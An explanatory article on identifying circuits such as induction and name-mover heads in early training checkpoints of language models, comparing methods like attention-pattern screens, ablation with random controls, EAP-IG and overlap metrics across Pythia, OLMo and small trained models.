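# Identifying Important Circuits from Early Training Checkpoints

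## Circuits, checkpoints and what it means to find a circuit early

A circuit is the small set of components in a neural network, with their connections, that produces a given behaviour, such as completing a name that has already appeared in the text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their answers, usually look for circuits in a finished model. They can also look in checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If an early checkpoint already contains the circuit, a researcher could find it long before training ends and watch it form. How well this works depends on the model, the method and what the researcher counts as finding the circuit.

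### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer in turn adds to that list. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head carries information between positions. At each position, it spreads a fixed amount of attention over the current and earlier tokens, then adds information from the tokens it attended to. The MLP block works on each position separately. Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has 16 layers of 8 heads, or 128 heads in total. OLMo 1B has the same number of layers and twice as many heads.

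Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model predicts the next token over a very large body of text. The weights are the numbers that determine what every head and MLP block does, and they start out random. Each training step adjusts them slightly to make the correct tokens in a batch of text more probable. Nobody assigns a job to any head, so any specialised heads in the finished model emerged during this process. A checkpoint records all the weights at one step.

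Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating or patching it. Ablating a head means switching it off, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measuring how much worse the model performs. Patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. For example, the sentence "When Ana and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to" should end in "Ana". If the second "Tom" becomes "Ana", the right ending becomes "Tom". A researcher can run the model on the original sentence, replace one head's output with its output from the altered sentence, and measure how much the prediction changes.

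Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, define a circuit as the smallest part of the model's graph of components and connections that is faithful to the behaviour. They test faithfulness by patching, which replaces the activity on every connection outside the proposed circuit with activity from the altered input. The circuit is faithful if the model still favours the right name. Circuits often include less than 5% of a model's connections, so the test replaces the activity on nearly all of them. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, works with a simpler kind of circuit, a list of heads that show a certain attention pattern and whose joint ablation lowers task performance more than ablating equally many random heads from the same layers. The faithfulness test shows whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, while the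 ablation test shows whether it is necessary. A set of heads can pass one test and fail the other, so comparing circuits across papers requires caution.

### Heads that recur

Much of the evidence on early circuits concerns induction, the continuation of a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is "Old Mrs Hale met Mrs" and each word is one token. A model capable of induction will predict "Hale". Two heads in different layers can do this together. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, records at the position of "Hale" that "Mrs" came before it. In the later layer, an induction head at the second "Mrs" matches the current token against such records, attends to "Hale", and raises the logit for "Hale". This mechanism also works on random tokens, so experimenters can test it with meaningless strings.

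Other heads attend elsewhere from the same final word. A duplicate-token head at the second "Mrs" attends to the first "Mrs". An attention sink sends most of its attention to the first token, here "Old", whatever the text is. By the end of training, sinks make up more than half of all heads in each of the three models in the billion-parameter class that Xu (2026) examined in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. A search that sorted heads only by their strongest attention pattern would therefore find mostly sinks, and could miss a head that also does some induction. Researchers measure these patterns with selectivity, a head's attention to the target position divided by its attention to a typical other position.

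Name-mover heads are part of the circuit for indirect object identification, the task with Ana and Tom. They attend to the name that should come next and copy it to the end of the sentence, but they depend on heads in earlier layers. Tigges and colleagues describe a chain in which induction and duplicate-token heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this to reduce the name-movers' attention to "Tom", and the name-movers copy "Ana". The types of heads in the circuit vary between models. Some larger Pythia models have duplicate-token heads in their circuits, but Pythia-160m, one of the smaller models they studied, does not.

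Successor heads respond to items that belong to a sequence and promote the next item, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" or "12" after "11". They help with the greater-than task, where a model has to complete "The siege lasted from 1732 to 17" so that the second year is later than the first.

### Why the finished model, and what else is available

Tigges and colleagues observe that most circuit work on language models examines only the end of pretraining, although companies often keep training the models they deploy. Starting there is sensible because a circuit explains a behaviour, and there is little to explain in a model that cannot yet do the task. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits extracted from checkpoints with poor task performance are generally not meaningful. Studying a model's development also requires its intermediate weights, which few developers used to publish.

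*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) released models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each. The checkpoints were saved before training, after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then every thousand steps up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. Models of every size were trained on the same data in the same order, so if two of them acquire a behaviour at different steps, differences in training data cannot be the cause.

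Two later runs from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) are much longer. AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) reports a training length of 3.05 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks consists of 64 smaller networks, only eight of which process any one token, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. *Output Dilution* (2026), a study of how such models represent moral distinctions, counts 244 public OLMoE checkpoints, spaced 5,000 steps apart.

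| Run | Earliest public copy | Last copy | 20 billion tokens as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | untrained weights | 300 billion tokens | 6.7% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens | 3,048 billion tokens | 0.7% |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 5,117 billion tokens | 0.4% |

"Early" means different things in runs of such different lengths. The same 20 billion tokens is a noticeable part of Pythia's training and almost none of OLMoE's, so a finding stated as a percentage can look more impressive just because the developers trained for longer. It is safer to give the token count as well. The first public checkpoint also limits how early an event can be dated. OLMoE's is at 20 billion tokens, and a head that already works there may have formed at any time up to then. Xu makes this point about the left edge of the OLMo and OLMoE curves.

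Early findings are judged against the circuit at the last checkpoint, so the end of each series needs care too. AI2 ended these runs with an annealing phase. For OLMo 1B, this phase used a higher-quality selection of the data and a learning rate (the size of each weight change) that fell to zero. Some of the difference between an early circuit and a final one might therefore come from annealing rather than the length of training. For OLMoE, it is not obvious which checkpoint is the last. According to AI2's model card, *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024), the main release started from the checkpoint at step 1,200,000 and annealed for another 23,842 steps. Xu lists the last checkpoint as step 1,223,842, which fits the annealed release, but gives it 5,117 billion tokens, the figure *Output Dilution* reports for step 1,220,000 of the ordinary series.

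A more consequential disagreement concerns the training data. Xu says that OLMo 1B and OLMoE were both trained on a corpus named DCLM, and so treats a comparison of the two as isolating the effect of architecture. But the model cards from AI2, the developer, list Dolma 1.7 as the data for OLMo 1B and a separate mix for OLMoE. I would trust AI2 here, so a difference between the two models could come from either the architecture or the data.

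Newer checkpoint series are filling some of the gaps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints from OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and two LLM360 models, as well as Pythia. AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps, or roughly 78 billion tokens. These checkpoints come from a rerun that started from the same initial weights as the official model, but large training jobs are not exactly repeatable, and AI2 warns that the two are not identical. A researcher who finds an attention head in the rerun should check that the official model has it too before treating checkpoints from both as a single training run.

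### Four questions inside one

Suppose someone reports that a circuit is present after 1% of training. The claim could rest on quite different observations.

The weakest claim is that the behaviour is present at the checkpoint. For the name task, one can test this without looking inside the model, by checking whether the right name has the higher logit when "Ana" and "Tom" are compared.

The next question is whether a checkpoint uses the same algorithm as the finished model, meaning the same sequence of steps, whichever heads carry them out. A partly trained model might do well on the name task by a cruder rule, such as favouring the name that came first, if that rule happened to give the right answer on the test sentences. To rule this out, a researcher has to intervene on the steps, for example by patching the heads that register the repeated name and checking that the name-movers' behaviour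 changes as it does in the finished model.

Checking whether the final heads have appeared means looking at particular components, because the algorithm can stay the same while one head takes over a step from another. Anyone who wants to follow or protect a specific head through training needs to know that it already performs its role.

The most demanding question is whether the early set of heads is the same as the final set. An early checkpoint may contain all the final heads along with others that will drop out later, with nothing at that point to distinguish the ones that will last. This matters in practice because Xu found that the early and final induction heads differ in all three runs in the table. Even an exact match between the two sets would not settle the question about the algorithm, because a head can stay in a circuit but change its role.

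### Recall, precision and overlap

Three ratios compare the set of heads found early with the set in the final circuit. Recall is the share of the final circuit's heads that were found early. Precision is the share of the heads found early that belong to the final circuit. Jaccard overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

Suppose the final circuit consists of heads A, B and C, and a search at an early checkpoint returns A, B, D, E and F. Recall is 2/3, since only C is missing, and precision is 2/5, since D, E and F are not in the final circuit. The two sets share two of six different heads, so the overlap is 2/6, or 1/3. If a stricter search returns only A, recall drops to 1/3 and precision rises to 1. The two sets now share one of three different heads, so the overlap is still 1/3.

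So the same overlap can come from a search that returned too much and from one that returned too little. This is no accident of the numbers chosen. The size of the combined set is the size of the early set plus the size of the final set, minus the heads they share. Dividing through by the number of shared heads gives, whenever there is at least one,

1/overlap = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

This formula is symmetric in precision and recall, so swapping their values does not change the overlap. Recall alone is no better a guide, because a search that returned all 128 heads of Pythia 1B would have perfect recall for any circuit in the model without showing which heads belong to it.

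Because the circuits are so small, the ratios also change in large steps. If the final circuit has three heads, recall can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so one head crossing a threshold changes it by 33 percentage points. An overlap of 1/3 is still well above chance, because five heads drawn at random from Pythia 1B would share only about 0.12 heads on average with a three-head circuit.

The measured overlap also depends on which checkpoints a study compares. Some studies compare neighbouring checkpoints, as *Output Dilution* does for the experts in OLMoE, but a high overlap between neighbours does not show that a circuit is close to its final state. If a circuit of ten heads swaps one of its original heads for a new one at every checkpoint, neighbouring checkpoints share nine of the eleven heads that appear in either, an overlap of 0.82, yet none of the original heads is left after ten checkpoints.

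## How a circuit is read from a partly trained model

Recall, precision and overlap compare lists of components, and each list depends on the procedure that produced it. Two procedures matter most for work on checkpoints. Xu's recipe is to find heads with a known attention pattern and then switch them off. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) estimates how much each connection in the model matters to a task, and it doesn't require a known pattern. The two procedures have different requirements and become usable at different points in training.

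### Effective rank

Xu published the recipe in May 2026, with induction as the main test case. The test batch has 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains filler, a pair of random tokens A and B, more filler, and then A again. A model capable of induction should predict B.

For every head, Xu records the output at the final A in all 2,000 sequences, which gives a matrix with one row per sequence. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ. The square of σ measures how much of the head's output lies along that direction. Dividing each square by their total gives shares that add up to 1:

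p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

If the output lies in a single direction, the only share is 1, the entropy is 0 and the effective rank is 1. If it spreads equally over four directions, each share is 1/4, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. Uneven shares over four directions give an effective rank between 1 and 4. For example, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6.

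Xu calls this the participation ratio, but that name usually refers to a different formula. Mechanistic Validity's *E08 — Participation Ratio* gives the usual formula as (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. Both formulas give 1 and 4 in the two simple cases. With the uneven shares above, the usual formula gives 1.9 and Xu's gives 2.6, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

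A head that attends to the same place regardless of the text adds nearly the same vector each time, so its effective rank is close to 1. A head that finds B and copies information about it adds a different vector for each B. Effective rank therefore rises when a head's output starts to depend on the input. But it does not show what the output depends on, so a head that copies the previous token can score as high as an induction head.

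To rank heads by their whole history, Xu adds up the scores over the checkpoints:

I = Σ_t max(effective rank_t − 1, 0) × Δ ln(tokens_t)

Subtracting 1 from the effective rank gives a head with constant output a score of zero. Because of the logarithm, training from 1 to 10 billion tokens counts as much as training from 10 to 100 billion. A head whose effective rank stays at 5 through either stretch adds 4 × ln 10, or about 9.2, to its score.

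Xu prefers this sum to a simpler score, the gap between a head's highest and lowest effective rank. The gap would place first-layer heads in Pythia models near the top of the ranking, because their effective rank starts at about 60, when their attention is still random, and later falls to between 2 and 30. The sum only partly avoids this problem, because an effective rank of 60 at the start still contributes 59, and on a logarithmic scale step 380 is already about halfway from step 1 to step 143,000. How much those early values count depends on which checkpoints the researcher includes. Xu reports that in the billion-parameter models the top-ranked heads are mostly general-purpose heads in the first two layers, and the induction heads rank lower.

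The calculation uses no correct answers, which Xu presents as an advantage. It still depends on the task, because the researcher first chooses a batch that requires induction and the position at which to record the output.

### The pattern screen

The pattern screen measures where each head attends from the final A. For induction, the target is B, the token just after the earlier A. Xu also measures attention to the preceding token, the earlier A, the first token, the current token, and the group of tokens two to five places back. Selectivity compares attention to the target with attention to a typical other position.

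Xu assigns each head to the pattern for which it has the highest selectivity, if that selectivity is at least 30. A head belongs to the induction circuit if its induction selectivity is at least 50. The threshold for the previous-token circuit is 100, because previous-token values are usually much higher. Xu applies the induction circuit threshold to every head, whatever its strongest pattern. Otherwise, the circuit would exclude a head in Pythia 410M that has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. Its strongest pattern would classify it as an attention sink, but switching it off alone halves the model's accuracy at induction.

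The formula for selectivity needs a correction. As printed, it divides the attention to the target by 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, this multiplies the attention by 255. Attention to a position cannot exceed 1, so selectivity could not exceed 255, but Xu reports about 98 million for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B.

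Xu probably divided by each head's measured attention to other positions. Xu lists these values for a smaller model, mostly 0.003 or 0.004, and the reported ratios fit them. For example, a head with 0.228 of its attention on the target and 0.003 on a typical other position has a selectivity of 76. Xu also had to use 32-bit numbers for the early Pythia checkpoints because the baseline attention was too small for 16-bit numbers, which left the ratio undefined. A fixed baseline of 1/255 is far too large to cause that problem. Anyone who adopts the thresholds should confirm the definition in Xu's released code.

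Suppose, then, that a head gives a share a of its attention to the target and spreads the rest over the other 255 positions. Its selectivity is

selectivity = 255a / (1 − a),

which rearranges to a = selectivity / (255 + selectivity).

| Selectivity | Share of attention on the target, measured denominator | Share under the printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| 50 | 16.4% | 19.6% |
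| 100 | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| 98 million | 99.9997% | impossible |

A head can therefore enter the induction circuit while more than four-fifths of its attention goes elsewhere. The ratio also becomes very large as the share approaches 100%, so one head can distort an average. In a model with 124 million parameters, the five heads ranked highest by summed effective rank have a mean selectivity of 5,791, compared with 155 for the five ranked highest by the gap. Xu offers this as evidence for ranking by the sum. But a single previous-token head with a selectivity of 27,776 accounts for 96% of the first group's total, and the other four average about 295.

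The 16% figure also depends on the denominator being an average over all other positions, including the first token. Take a head with 90% of its attention on the first token, 2% on B and 8% spread over the remaining 254 positions. Its induction selectivity is about 5, which fails the screen, but would be about 63 and pass if the average left out the first token. In models where most heads are sinks, this choice could change which heads are included in the circuit.

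To see how high selectivity gets by chance, Xu measured selectivity towards randomly chosen positions, with 500 draws at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints. The 99th percentile stayed between 1.45 and 2.08 from step 1,000 to the end of training, so the same threshold can be used at every checkpoint in that range. But the largest draws exceeded 50 at four of the five checkpoints and reached 767 at one, which Xu attributes to sharply focused heads whose usual target happened to be the position drawn. A selectivity of 50 is therefore far above typical noise but does not prove that a head does induction.

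The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia 410M, where ablating all heads above it brought induction accuracy to zero. Xu applied it to the billion-parameter models and checked it afterwards. For OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 select the same four heads. For Pythia 1B, a threshold of 50 selects three heads, 30 selects six and 10 selects eleven. Ablating the three removes 94% of the accuracy, so they are the core of the circuit, but the circuit has no clear boundary.

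### Ablation and its control

A head may attend to B and still contribute nothing to the prediction. Xu therefore sets the outputs of all the selected heads to zero and measures how often the model still ranks B first. Zeroing them together matters because heads can substitute for one another, so removing one at a time can make each look unnecessary.

The matched-random control removes the same number of heads from each of the same layers, chosen at random from those the screen did not select. Without this control, the effect of the ablation can look more specific to the selected heads than it is. In OLMoE, removing the four induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30%, a drop nearly three-quarters as large.

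One random set of heads is not always enough as a control. For the eleven Pythia 1B heads with a selectivity of at least 10, Xu's original random set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, and Xu could not find the reason. Eight more random sets produced accuracies between 0.65% and 28.30%, with a mean of 8.02%. A researcher who drew only the set with the lowest accuracy would have concluded that almost any eleven heads in those layers mattered as much as the selected ones. Xu recommends at least five random sets when the control has a large or unexpected effect. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) uses ten for each combination of task and model.

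The low starting accuracy makes these comparisons less reliable. Pythia 1B gets 81 of the 2,000 sequences right (4.05%). OLMo 1B gets 20 right, so an ablation can lower its accuracy by at most 1 percentage point.

Setting an output to zero is also a choice, since a model may never produce a zero there in normal use. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* compares zeroing a head's output with replacing it by its average. Zeroing one head reduced the activity of an internal feature associated with induction by 57%, while substituting the average raised it by 7%. The choice does not always matter this much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

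Heads selected by their attention pattern may be only part of a circuit, even when the ablation result is clear. Xu's induction heads and previous-token heads in Pythia 1B share no heads, yet removing either set brings induction close to zero, because the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads. The induction pattern picks out only the last stage of the mechanism. For tasks with more stages, a researcher may not know which pattern to look for. Xu's *Pattern Selectivity* paper covers four such tasks, including the name task and the greater-than task, in the same three models of about a billion parameters each. The procedure worked across the models, but the circuits it identified differed.

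### Scoring every connection with EAP-IG

Tigges and colleagues needed a method fast enough for many checkpoints. Of the fast methods, they chose EAP-IG because it is good at finding faithful circuits. EAP-IG compares a clean input, such as the original sentence about Ana and Tom, with a corrupted one, such as the altered sentence that should end in "Tom". A metric measures how well the model does, here the logit of "Ana" minus the logit of "Tom".

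The direct way to score a connection is to patch it, run the model again and see how the metric changes. That takes a separate run for each connection, which becomes too slow for large models and long series of checkpoints. EAP-IG estimates all the effects in a fixed number of runs:

score = (corrupted activity − clean activity) × average gradient of the metric

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes with small changes in the activity. EAP-IG averages this gradient over several points on a straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one.

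This example shows why the gradients are averaged. Suppose the metric equals a connection's activity up to a value of 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. The clean activity is 2 and the corrupted activity is 0, so patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. The gradient at the clean input is 0, so a method that used only this gradient would give the connection a score of 0. A quarter and three-quarters of the way from the corrupted activity to the clean one, the activity is 0.5 and 1.5, and the gradients are 1 and 0. Their average is 1/2. Multiplying by the activity difference of −2 gives −1, the same as the effect of patching.

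Tigges and colleagues then rank the connections by the absolute value of their scores and use a binary search to look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance. The search starts with a range from one connection to 5% of the total. At each step, they build a circuit of the middle size from the top-ranked connections and apply the faithfulness test. If it passes, they continue among smaller sizes, and otherwise among larger ones.

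This shortcut finds the smallest passing size only if adding connections never turns a passing circuit into a failing one. Adding connections could do so, because a ranking that ignores signs includes connections that favour the wrong name. The circuit may also leave out components that matter only when others fail. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no definitive way to verify that a circuit is complete.

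The warning about checkpoints with poor task performance matters because a circuit passes if it keeps 80% of the model's performance, however low that performance is. If the finished model prefers the right name by a logit difference of 3, a circuit must reach 2.4. A checkpoint that has not learned the task might show a difference of 0.02 by chance, and then a circuit needs only 0.016, which an arbitrary handful of connections could supply. If the difference happens to be −0.02, keeping 80% of performance has no sensible meaning. The scores are also unreliable at such a checkpoint, because swapping the names barely changes the metric and connections are ranked by tiny effects that may have nothing to do with the task. The search can still return a circuit, and nothing in the list of connections shows that it is meaningless.

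Li and Subramani applied attribution methods to the checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. The same components recurred across examples most strongly in the first 32 billion tokens of training, and less strongly after that. But the model's accuracy stayed around chance for most of training, and they found the effects of ablation hard to interpret. Attribution can therefore identify very consistent components before the model can do the task, perhaps because those components matter to almost any prediction.

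The ablation test can't be used on a model that never predicts B, because there is no accuracy to lose. The pattern screen still works, since a researcher can measure attention to B in such a model. At the earliest checkpoints, the recipe can therefore show that a head has the right attention pattern but not that the model depends on it.

### One model, several circuits

Li and Subramani also tested how much the choice of method affects the result by comparing EAP-IG with relevance patching. Relevance patching uses the same activity differences but replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit for the prediction backwards from layer to layer, keeping the total the same. They used five fully trained models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, ranging from addition to school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top-scoring 10% of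 attention heads and MLP blocks. The circuit for a task consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples.

Circuits found by the two methods for the same model and task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. If the two circuits are equally large, they share about 37% of their components. That is above chance, since two random tenths of a model would overlap by about 0.05, but the other method did not find most of each circuit. For individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, the overlap was 0.16. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

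MLP blocks explain part of this. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit that takes a tenth of the components and consists almost entirely of MLP blocks has to include most of the 26, whatever the task. The figure of 0.23 therefore may not apply to circuits made only of attention heads, where agreement between methods might be better or worse.

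Circuits found by attribution methods may not be specific to their tasks. Removing an EAP-IG circuit for one task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits of the other tasks. For relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. A matched-random control can't reveal this problem, because removing components that matter to every task also reduces accuracy more than removing a random selection. Studies of early checkpoints would therefore benefit from also ablating the circuit of an unrelated task.

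The circuit also varies with the examples used to find it. Under EAP-IG, the task circuit contained a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an individual example. When Li and Subramani kept only the components selected in every example, average coverage fell to 38.5%. For individual neurons, the median was 3.9% even without this requirement. A circuit built from many examples can be fairly stable at the level of heads and MLP blocks, while one built from a few prompts may reflect those particular prompts. Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts for the name task after finding that larger sets did not give much better results.

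Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, treat this dependence on examples as the central problem. They cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that EAP-IG circuits changed markedly when the prompts defining a behaviour were paraphrased. Anani and colleagues' method deletes examples at random, runs the circuit search on the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component in the circuit if the share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold τ, and excludes it if the share that exclude it exceeds τ. Otherwise it leaves the component undecided.

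The reward for discarding examples is a guarantee. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, no verdict of in or out changes if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log(p)⌋

and p is the probability of deleting each example. With τ at 0.95 and p at 0.9, the expression inside the brackets is about 5.7, so r is 5. The price is that each run sees only a tenth of the data. For a set of 70 prompts, that is about seven. Deleting half the examples would be gentler, but then r is 0 for any τ below 1 and the guarantee covers no changes at all.

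Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. With EAP-IG as the underlying search, the language circuits needed up to 80% fewer connections at equal or better accuracy. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. A search that systematically overrates MLP blocks can do so on every subsample, and those blocks would then pass the vote.

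### When a difference counts as turnover

A low overlap between two checkpoints can come from errors in the method, even if the circuit hasn't changed. Suppose the true circuit has ten heads, and a method finds each of them with a probability of 80% and adds two wrong heads that differ from run to run. Each run returns ten heads on average. Two runs on the same checkpoint share about 6.4 heads, because each true head has a 64% chance of appearing in both. The two runs together contain about 13.6 distinct heads, so the overlap is 6.4/13.6, or about 0.47.

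If training then replaces five of the ten heads, a run before the change and a run after it share only about 3.2 heads, and the overlap falls to 0.19. The drop from the baseline of 0.47 is the evidence for turnover, which means that components enter and leave the circuit while the behaviour persists. Comparing 0.19 with a perfect score of 1 would greatly exaggerate the change. Researchers can estimate the baseline by extracting the circuit several times at one checkpoint with different samples of examples, then check whether the overlap between checkpoints is clearly lower.

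The 0.23 between EAP-IG and relevance patching is a reason for caution when a study uses one method to find the early circuit and another to find the final one. It is the wrong baseline for a study that uses EAP-IG throughout, because EAP-IG may overrate the same components at both checkpoints. Such consistent errors can also make a circuit look more stable than it is. If both lists consist mainly of the same general-purpose MLP blocks, the task-specific heads could all change and the overlap would barely change.

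Voting over subsamples of the examples, as in *Certified Circuits*, suggests a stricter rule for deciding whether an individual component has changed between checkpoints. If a head is voted into the circuit at one checkpoint and out of it at another, the choice of examples can't easily explain the change. A move between "in" and "no verdict" is weaker evidence, because the head might only have become harder to classify.

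The main risk with the pattern screen comes from its threshold. With a threshold of 50, if one head in a three-head circuit slips from a selectivity of 51 to 49, the overlap falls from 1 to 2/3, although the head's attention to the target has only dropped from 16.7% to 16.1%. Changing the threshold can lower the overlap further. At the last Pythia 1B checkpoint, the overlap is only 0.5 between the three heads selected at 50 and the six selected at 30, and 0.27 between those three and the eleven selected at 10. Xu uses the same 2,000 sequences at every checkpoint, which removes one source of variation, but has not systematically tested how the results in the billion-parameter models depend on that batch.

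Plotting each head's selectivity over training avoids most of this confusion. A head whose selectivity falls from 150 to 3 has gone from about 37% of its attention on the target to about 1%, a drop that any reasonable threshold would detect. Testing whether the head has left the circuit still requires ablating it at both checkpoints and comparing the results with ablations of several random sets. If removing the head still lowers accuracy more than removing random heads from its layer, it has lost the attention pattern but still contributes to the behaviour.

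## Small models trained for the purpose

Researchers who train their own models have more control than those who rely on public checkpoints. They can save checkpoints as often as they like, choose a task whose solution they understand, and intervene while the model is learning. They can also repeat the run with a different random seed, the number that determines the initial weights. All this is practical with small models because they take little compute to train.

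### Sudden behaviour, gradual circuits

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training. The small ones, with one to six layers, were trained on about 10 billion tokens and had 200 checkpoints each. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by how they attended and copied on repeated sequences of random tokens.

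In models with at least two layers, these heads formed abruptly, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens into training in the small models. Olsson and colleagues give 2.5 to 5 billion as the general range. As the heads formed, the models became much better at using earlier text. They measured this as the difference in loss, a penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position.

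The shared timing could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A one-layer model cannot normally form an induction head, because it has no earlier layer for the previous-token head. The modified architecture let each head mix information about the preceding token into its matching step. One-layer models then showed the same improvement, and two-layer models showed it sooner. Ablations in small models without MLP blocks also showed that almost all of the ability to use earlier text depended on induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. This result is about induction heads as a group and does not show whether the same individual heads were responsible throughout.

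A circuit can also grow slowly even when the model's behaviour changes abruptly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer model to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

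Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished model adds. It turns the two numbers a and b into angles, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer c with a sum of waves:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each α_k is the strength of one wave, and k takes five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call the key frequencies. Every wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, but a single wave also gives some wrong answers nearly the same score. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the second wave rules it out.

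Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could look for the circuit at earlier checkpoints. They removed the five waves from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs, which should barely hurt a model that has only memorised the answers. They also measured the loss with only the five waves kept. Up to epoch 1,400, the model was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing the waves hurt the model more and more, and the loss with only the waves began to fall, while the model's ordinary loss on both training and unseen pairs stayed flat. The circuit therefore developed for about 8,000 epochs without a visible change in behaviour. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised solution.

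So the final circuit was present well before the behaviour, but Nanda and colleagues found it by reading the frequencies from the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that researchers usually derive such measures this way. Someone studying the model at epoch 5,000 would not have the list of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest testing all 56 possible frequencies and taking the one whose removal harms performance most. That removes the need for the list, but the researcher still has to know that the model adds using waves. Their measures also could not predict when performance would jump.

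Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training to find the cause of the jump. They trained two-layer models on sequences of two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two, for which the model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to use the context. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, as the model guessed between the two labels, then rose suddenly to 99.99%.

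Singh and colleagues then forced parts of the mechanism to work perfectly from the first step and let the model learn the rest, a method they call clamping. When the model only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that the jump comes from three parts that depend on one another: recording the preceding token, matching the image and copying the label. Correcting the attention at each checkpoint of a normal run gave a misleading result. Copying still seemed to appear abruptly, because in that run the model had been learning it alongside the other two parts. A checkpoint test can therefore show when a component appears without showing what delayed it.

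The timing also depends on the task. Matching took longer to learn when there were more image classes, and copying took longer when there were more labels. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified model, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time. When a head forms in one small model is therefore a poor guide to when the same type of head will form in a model with different data or a longer context.

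### Catching the heads as they form

Xu tested whether effective rank could identify the important heads without an analysis of the finished model. The test model had 51 million parameters and 128 heads, in layers numbered 0 to 7. Xu trained it from six seeds on simple stories, with a retrieval task mixed in at a rate of 10%. Each retrieval example contained a secret code, then other text, then a prompt for the code. The code was one of 512 single-token codewords.

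On the first seed, the effective rank of four heads in layer 0 rose from between 1.6 and 2.8 at step 400 to about 22 by step 800, which suggests that their output had started to depend on the codeword. The next largest rise was 12, and every other head rose by less than 10. Xu then ablated the four heads together at three checkpoints.

| Step | Accuracy of the intact model | Four selected heads removed | Control heads removed | Layers of the control heads |
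|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.982 | 0.396 | 0.982 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.843 | 0.151 | 0.847 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.173 | 0.995 | 6 and 7 |

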